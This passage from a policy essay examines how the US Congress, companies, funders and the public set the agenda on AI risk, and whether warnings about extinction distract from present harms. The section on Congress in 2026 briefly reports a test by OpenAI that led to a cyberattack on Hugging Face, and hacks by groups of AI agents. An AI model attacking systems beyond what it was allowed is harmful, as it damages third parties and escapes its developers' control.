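A second model gives better evidence of who influences whom, because it includes all three groups at once and predicts each group's messages using those from the previous two weeks. Public attention explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, but Congress had no such influence on the public.

Even so, the public could react to an issue before Congress does without causing Congress to act. If a company demonstrates a startling new product on a Friday, enthusiasts might post about it that weekend and congressional staff might draft something the following week. The public would appear to lead Congress even if both were reacting to the company. Schiff's models don't include events of this kind, or elections.

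People who put #AI in their messages may also be a poor sample of the public. Only 5% of their messages used the ethics keywords, compared with 28% of those from Congress. Over the three years, the ethics share rose from almost nothing to about half of Congress's AI messages, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Someone other than these users must have drawn Congress to ethics, perhaps academics, campaigners or journalists. Competition's share of Congress's AI messages also rose, from almost nothing to about a quarter, so neither frame obviously crowded out the other.

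The data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release, when few voters had used a chatbot. Newer research doesn't necessarily test the same relationship. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a conference paper from April 2026, sorts presidential speeches and congressional records by theme. This method can show what politicians discuss, but not whether the public led them to discuss it.

In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*, Representative Zoe Lofgren said that colleagues were getting more and more questions about AI from constituents. The article also attributes lawmakers' interest to self-promotion, since AI offers ambitious members a quick way to become better known. Both motives would make Congress respond to public concern, but neither determines which AI risk it chooses to address.

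### Congress after the cyber incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a test by OpenAI led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley later sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and announced plans for a subcommittee investigation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). By mid-September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that recent hacks by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

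Another set of Senate talks involved the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse reports that the main motive for their bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. News of the talks came within days of the resignation but about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. This is consistent with Jones and Baumgartner's theory that pressure accumulates until one more signal takes it past a threshold, but senators might have responded to such a striking warning without any hacks.

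As Kingdon would predict, members of Congress promoted proposals they already had. Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague had a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had a broader bill called the Frontier Act. The Cruz and Klobuchar talks produced a newer idea, which Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes as a "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

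Legislation did not follow as quickly as attention. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled and that no committee action was possible before the election. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's bill. The Senate did pass Warner's separate bill on cybersecurity in health care.

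The voluntary accord with six AI companies didn't need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president signed it the same day the stalled talks became public. California's governor had recently signed two laws on outside checks of AI, one for frontier models, but legislators had begun work on both well before the summer. In this case, public attention quickly led to letters, investigations and draft bills, but whether new legal duties were adopted depended on who could block them.

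The attention could still have a lasting effect. House Democrats planned to create a select committee on AI, with the power to demand evidence, if they won the chamber. A committee has staff and a remit, so it can keep working on a risk after news coverage stops. But members of existing committees with a role in AI had reason to resist losing that role.

AI may also be taking Congress's time from other technology issues. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), the public affairs executive Joseph Hoefer says that AI has "effectively frozen" progress on them because Congress has limited capacity. Long disputes over privacy and social media had lost prominence to debates about AI infrastructure and national security. This is a plausible account from someone who follows Congress professionally, but it isn't a measurement. But the newsletter also reports that in January 2026,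 during the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, the Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims of such images sue. The Senate could still act on a present harm when it was visible and had few defenders.

### How companies influence what officials consider

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence produces policy that serves private interests at the public's expense. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues emphasise that influence alone isn't capture, because officials often need what companies know. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. They didn't contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

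| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Workshops where companies tell officials which harms matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for laboratories and lending computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as out of date |
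| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and joint events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Support for candidates who oppose regulation |

The interviewer showed people a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the list may have prompted some of the answers. The counts also don't measure how often any of the channels worked. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They were more worried about the future, and most feared weak rules or none.

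The interviews are most useful for explaining how companies can shape an agenda without asking anyone to drop a topic. An AI ethics researcher said that companies keep discussion focused on generated text and images, which leaves police, military and surveillance uses in the background. Companies also promote their own measures of success. For example, if officials judge fairness by the diversity of people in generated pictures, a developer can pass that test without changing how AI affects jobs or inequality.

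Companies can have a similar effect by supplying expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to large technology companies, which have an interest in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details because they have more data than the other participants. Consumer groups and trade unions can contribute less to such debates. But excluding companies would also deprive legislators of useful knowledge. The same staffer described a hearing where industry witnesses mixed such knowledge with points that helped their employer, and legislators would have had trouble getting one without the other.

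Companies also gain influence by controlling access to their models. The British institute, for example, depends on voluntary testing. Several interviewees complained that developers withheld information about training data, and one said OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Companies can also influence officials by funding research, though this works more slowly. Few universities can afford the computing power to study large models, so academics often need a company's help and may choose projects that are useful to it. A company can also benefit without changing anyone's opinion, by giving professorships, time away from teaching or seats on advisory boards to researchers who already agree with it. Their conclusions may be sincere, but officials will hear from them more often than from equally good researchers without that support.

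Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much less cautious than Wei and colleagues. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), they identify 249 instances of mechanisms they associate with capture, most often attempts to shape the debate and ways of evading existing laws. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. These counts describe common tactics well, but calling a tactic a mechanism of capture doesn't show that it changed a policy.

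### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying spending has grown rapidly since those interviews. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) reported that lobbyists' income from AI reached a record in the last quarter of 2025 and that overriding state AI laws was one of the year's main lobbying subjects. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Older technology companies still spend heavily. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), though not all of that concerned AI.

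Political donations are much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked political groups before the midterm elections. The Center campaigns for tighter limits on such spending, and its total combines donors with opposing goals.

The best-known example is the New York congressional primary in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's law on frontier developers, made AI regulation central to his campaign. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with funding from investors in OpenAI, opposed him. A rival network, Public First, which Anthropic has helped fund, supported him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of research by The Intercept, reports that the two networks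 spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race. Bores lost, but he said the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, the spending against him gave the issue more publicity than he could have bought.

Industry money also did badly in the general election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with results. The $250 million includes spending by cryptocurrency groups, so it overstates what the AI industry spent. The money may still have had some effect, since most of the races the groups spent on were in safe seats, and the winners there will help write any AI law. Other legislators may also have seen what happened to Bores and decided not to propose such a law, and non-decisions of this kind would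 leave no record.

### Campaign groups and safety-focused funders

Advocacy groups lobby lawmakers, as companies do. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Some signatories, such as the Future of Life Institute, are best known for warning about extreme risks. Others, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, work mostly on harm to consumers and children.

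Groups that work on present harms joined this coalition and signed a warning about catastrophes, which is evidence that the two sets of risks don't simply compete. But in the letter, frontier safeguards are the minimum for any law, while child safety rules for chatbots are something else that deserves attention, so a senator who followed it closely would deal with frontier risks first.

Funders who worry about extreme risks use some of the same channels as companies. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on such risks, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. Even without following a funder's instructions, a fellow may affect an office's agenda if the office has someone who knows about biological weapons and nobody who knows about hiring software. The same concern applies to companies, which have also paid for technical staff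 in Congress.

Industry probably has far more money than supporters of regulation. In 2023, companies and trade groups employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation, but the spending for Bores shows that he exaggerated.

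Neither side's priorities necessarily match the public's. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. The most prominent Senate talks that September were about catastrophic risks from AI models.

### Whether companies exaggerate extreme risks or play them down

Some critics say AI companies promote extreme risks so that politicians will neglect present harms, while others say companies play those risks down so that politicians will leave their models alone. Both accusations assume that companies dislike regulation, so evidence of that dislike can't show which is right. They differ in which rules they imply a company would accept.

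| | If companies promote extreme risks to avoid rules on present harms | If companies play down extreme risks to avoid rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| What they say about catastrophes | They are a serious possibility | They are speculation |
| Which rules they prefer | Rules on the most advanced models | Rules on particular uses, such as hiring |
| Which laws they fight hardest | Laws on discrimination, privacy and child safety | Laws on testing and releasing models |

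Most of what Wei and colleagues' interviewees described fits the second column. They said companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. In Europe, companies had tried to raise the AI Act's computing threshold so that it would cover fewer models. Some executives had told policymakers that anyone who really understood AI wouldn't be afraid of it. Rules on uses largely address present harms, so a company trying to distract politicians from those harms would have little reason to ask for such rules.

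Leading the Future's campaign against Bores also fits the second column, because the law he wrote addresses catastrophic harm from frontier models. Anthropic's support for Bores doesn't fit that column, and it could fit the first only with separate evidence that Anthropic also fought rules on present harms. The company may simply believe its warnings. It may also gain commercially, because a developer that already runs expensive safety tests benefits when the law makes its rivals run them. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave that explanation for large companies in general, though only three interviews discussed using regulation to weaken competitors.

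OpenAI's position is harder to classify because it has changed. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Washington a few years ago in favour of broad regulation, but by 2025 the company was trying to avoid it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. By then its own test had caused the attack on Hugging Face, and politicians of both parties were drafting bills, so it may have wanted to influence rules it expected anyway. Meanwhile, a political network with money from OpenAI's investors was still opposing candidates who favoured state AI laws.

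States regulate both kinds of risk. Colorado has a law on discrimination by algorithms, and New York has one on frontier models. A company that wants Congress to override all state AI laws could be trying to escape either kind, so its opposition isn't evidence for one accusation over the other.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft under discussion in the Senate combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. If the override covered laws like Colorado's, companies could accept federal rules on catastrophes in exchange for escaping state rules on discrimination. Even if no company planned it, this would be the outcome that critics of extreme-risk warnings have feared since 2023.

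American lobbying disclosures don't settle the matter, because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. The changes each company requested to the Senate draft would reveal more. A company that mainly wanted to escape rules on present harms should lose interest in the bill if senators limited the override to laws on frontier models. A company that mainly wanted to protect its models from regulation should try to weaken the duty of care and the blocking power. A company that believed its own warnings should support both provisions even without an override.

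## Does attention to extreme risks distract from present harms?

A company's warning about a catastrophe could draw attention away from harm that is already happening, whether or not the warning is sincere. Researchers have tested this idea in experiments on members of the public, but it matters most for institutes and legislatures, where there is much less evidence.

### The claim and its proposed mechanism

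On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The journal *Nature* soon responded with an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention. Critics in the industry included Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who worried that speculative predictions would crowd out nearer problems. Britain's House of Lords later took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

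Most critics didn't explain how this distraction would happen, but Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed an explanation in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money and academics can't study every risk. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so they tend to concentrate on the same few subjects. If prominent scientists all talk about extinction, regulators may focus on it too and have less time for privacy, biased decisions or AI's effect on workers. Rules written for a future superintelligence may also suit today's problems badly. For example, limits on releasing open models could make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

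Attention to extreme risks takes time from other subjects, but not necessarily from present AI harms. A minister who spends an afternoon on extinction risk might otherwise have spent it on migration, which Richards and colleagues also named among the subjects that could suffer. They listed cybersecurity among the current AI concerns that would lose attention, but it has since become one of the best-protected subjects on the British and American agendas, partly because governments came to see it as a frontier risk too.

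Later versions of the claim are about power as well as attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) summarises David Thorstad's argument that companies talk about extinction to look responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to deal with the harm they cause now. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff argued throughout 2025 that such talk diverts regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) suggests that officials might go along with this because hardly anyone disagrees that humanity should survive, so the subject can seem neutral and could be what Bachrach and Baratz called a "safe" issue.

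Attention to extreme risks could also increase concern about present harms. Someone who reads that developers can't reliably control their models may become more suspicious of the same companies' hiring software. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about it. In his view, campaigners on extreme risks and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other since Biden's 2023 order, though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

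### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extreme risks makes people less worried about present ones. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an online survey panel, for three experiments in 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

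Participants were split into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

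Participants then rated both kinds of risk on three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the harm happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
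|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
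| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 p-values would probably fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

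The headlines made people more worried about existential risks. Worry about immediate risks also rose in six of the seven estimates, although only one of those increases is clearly more than chance. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, is the best support for the distraction claim in the data, though it narrowly misses statistical significance. Perhaps a biased loan decision seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

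The third experiment didn't repeat that result. Its p-value before adjustment implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the experiments differed in two ways that might matter. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated only one statement about each kind of risk, whereas those in the third rated them all. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

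Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, since an existential harm could end humanity. Some may have rated the impact of extinction low because they didn't believe it would happen, although they were asked to suppose that it did.

### Why unchanged opinions don't settle the matter for institutions

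An institute with 100 staff can't assign 90 of them to every risk, even if everyone there rates every risk 9 out of 10. Suppose every member of a legislative committee rates the importance of AI bias at 8 and extinction at 5. After a year of warnings, their rating for extinction rises to 9 and their rating for bias stays at 8. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's would find no distraction, because concern about bias hasn't fallen. But if the committee has time for only one bill, its subject will change from bias to extinction.

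Conversely, a news story might make voters less worried about bias while a regulator with a legal duty and a protected budget kept working on it. Public concern has only an indirect effect on most oversight bodies, and Schiff's study of Congress found no clear link even between public and congressional attention to AI ethics.

The experiments also gave people five headlines in a single survey, whereas a minister may hear the same warning for months from scientists, officials and company heads, and may then hire some of them as advisers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how institutions distribute money, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes also qualified the finding, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*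 that long-term risks don't "automatically" get attention at the expense of present ones.

### Laws, searches, followers and grants in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance analyst looked beyond surveys for signs of distraction. The analyst acknowledged being closer to the people who worry about extreme risks than to their critics. Across five kinds of evidence, the analyst found little sign of distraction, but considered each kind weak by itself.

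The first was policy, where Biden's order covered present harms as well as frontier models. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present concerns. The analyst counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out, but thought an international meeting might reasonably concentrate on risks that cross borders. These documents show that officials still wrote about present harms, but not how staff were divided between present harms and extreme risks.

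The analyst also used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction from AI affected searches for 14 other subjects, people and organisations. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of them. Among the other four, some effects were positive and some were negative.

| Search topic | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
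|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises extinction warnings | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is modest, about enough to move a topic from a typical day to one busier than 62% of days. The estimates are causal only if nothing besides general interest in AI affects searches about extinction and searches for the other topic at the same time, which is unlikely. If a Senate hearing covered both extinction and biased software, it would increase both kinds of search, and this would wrongly appear in the model as an effect of one on the other. The analyst accepted that the model was inaccurate. Searches for "copyright" are also a poor measure, since most may have nothing to do with AI.

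The third kind of evidence was follower counts on Twitter, now X. Well-known critics such as Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender gained followers faster during or just after the wave of extinction warnings. But journalists who covered the warnings often wanted a critic to quote, so some of the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction rather than the critics' work on bias.

Grants are harder to explain in this way. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years ($114,000 a year), and in August 2023 it gave another $1.33 million over three (about $443,000 a year). In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Organisations working on current harms were evidently not short of new money. However, foundations may take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions could predate the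 warnings. The foundations might also have given more without the warnings.

The last comparison was with climate change. Concern about it might have distracted governments from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but many rich countries reduced air pollution as they grew more concerned about the climate. The analyst didn't think this settled the question even for the environment, since pollution might have fallen faster if climate change hadn't competed for governments' attention.

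All of this evidence comes from the first few months after the warnings. It makes a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but it can't show whether institutes later hired fewer specialists in those harms.

### Whether present harms crowd out extreme risks

The public usually finds present harms more urgent, so extreme risks might be the ones that lose attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. They therefore had to choose between risks, as a legislature must, instead of rating everything highly.

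Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health came next, and existential risk came last, so present harms didn't consistently rank above frontier risks. The order also varied by age, with existential risk fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who campaign for action on catastrophic risks, recommend gaining public support through more familiar concerns. Google searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that a visible present harm can make people more interested in regulating AI. But a law prompted by such a story might deal only with chatbots for teenagers and do nothing about pathogens.

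Their test also predates the AI agent attacks and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher in 2026, and more recent polls show widespread fear of extreme risks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. The first worry would include a terrorist using AI to make a weapon, so the question doesn't separate present from future harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own.

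Worry about jobs was increasing too. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) describes concern about jobs in both parties and says eight in ten people want humans to keep control of AI.

An earlier comparison by YouGov found that worry about extinction and about particular harms from AI had both risen since March 2025, though fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. The two worries would be unlikely to rise together if they competed strongly, but news about AI could be increasing both. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share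 of conservatives has stayed at about 45%.

Other figures suggest the opposite, and some contradict each other. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a campaigner's essay, cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by the same foundation, where Trippenbach works, as evidence that such concern was steady at around 60%. Differences in the survey questions may explain the discrepancy, but until someone reconciles the figures, they are poor evidence of a decline.

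The same essay compares about 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk in February 2026 with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. Signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, so the numbers exaggerate the difference, but the petition did stop the data centre.

The concerns the public finds most urgent and the ones officials work on don't match very well. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns, and they worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Safety institutes do some work on misinformation and scams, but rarely on authoritarian control. None of these surveys shows that work on a present harm has taken staff away from extreme risks. The better evidence for that kind of diversion is still the duty of Europe's data protection authorities to handle complaints.

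### Policies that both camps can support

Before the 2023 dispute, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argued that the two camps could often support the same policy for different reasons. It borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People can make such an agreement when they share an urgent practical problem but are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon. In the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, countries agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

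| Policy area | Reason for someone worried about present harms | Reason for someone worried about extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Care in publishing AI research that others could misuse | Criminals could exploit vulnerable people | Openly available advanced AI could be dangerous |
| International rules on military AI | Weapons in use now can harm civilians | More capable systems could cause a catastrophe |
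| Action against AI-made disinformation | It already misleads voters | A misled society can't respond well to a crisis |
| Limits on AI that secretly influences people | It invades privacy and exploits users | It could let one generation fix its values permanently |

Even strong critics of extinction warnings agree with those who issue them on some policies. Richards and colleagues, for instance, think everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

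Stix and Maas wanted cooperation partly because they expected ideas about AI policy to become harder to change, and thought politicians would take a united group of experts more seriously than two rival ones. They contrast biologists, who met at Asilomar in 1975 and set common safety standards for genetic engineering, with nanotechnology researchers, whose public quarrel in 2003 may have reduced their influence. These are only a few examples, and the biologists may have agreed more easily because their differences were smaller.

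They also describe the weaknesses of such agreements. An agreement may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may stop a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also be too vague to matter. For example, a promise of "responsible AI development" commits people to nothing, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests.

Even a specific agreement may not settle how to divide a fixed amount of work. Suppose both camps help to pass a law that requires an independent audit of every major model. The auditor has 20 working days for each model, but proper tests for weapons knowledge and for discrimination take 15 days each. The law's supporters agree that audits are necessary, but that doesn't determine how the auditor should divide the 20 days. A bigger budget would solve the problem if qualified testers were available. Otherwise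 someone has to rank the risks, which the agreement had allowed both camps to avoid.

A legislature has the same problem when it schedules debates. In September 2026, campaign groups sent Senate leaders a letter that included a shared demand for audits but still put frontier safeguards first. Some policies also set the camps against each other. Restricting open models, for example, might reduce misuse but make it harder for outside researchers to look for bias.

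### How to test crowding out inside an oversight body

A better test would track staff and money instead of opinions. Researchers would need an oversight body's records for at least two years on either side of an outside event that made one risk more urgent, such as a major cyberattack. For each risk, they would count staff hours, spending, vacant posts and rejected proposals each quarter. They would also need a comparable body in a country where the event had attracted little attention.

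Suppose both bodies start with 20 people working on bias, and only the first experiences the shock.

| | Bias staff before | Bias staff two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body that experienced the shock | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Comparison body | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −8 |

The bias team at the first body grew, but it has eight fewer people than if it had grown like the other body's team. Statisticians call this comparison difference-in-differences. It works only if the two teams would have grown equally without the shock, so researchers should check that they were growing at similar rates beforehand.

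A new minister would be a poor choice of shock because the minister could cause both changes directly, as in the British remit change of 2025. News about AI also crosses borders quickly, so a famous attack would probably affect the comparison body too and make the difference look smaller than it is.

Comparing bias projects within the first body would help show whether its cyber team is taking their staff. Software engineers can move from testing for bias to testing for cyberattack fairly easily, but people who survey job applicants can't. If the cyber team is taking staff, bias projects that need engineers should shrink more than those that need survey researchers. If both shrink equally, it is more likely that the body decided to do less work on bias in general. The researchers should also leave out any money that the treasury had restricted to security.

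The same design would also test whether present harms delay work on extreme risks. After a scandal like the one over Grok's sexualised images, researchers could check whether the bodies that had to respond delayed their work on weapons or loss of control.

There are few AI oversight bodies, so a single comparison would be closer to a case study than to proof of a general rule. The main obstacle to making one is that bodies such as the British institute don't publish how many staff work on each risk. A national auditor, such as the GAO in the United States, could ask for those figures and publish them without revealing how any secret test works.
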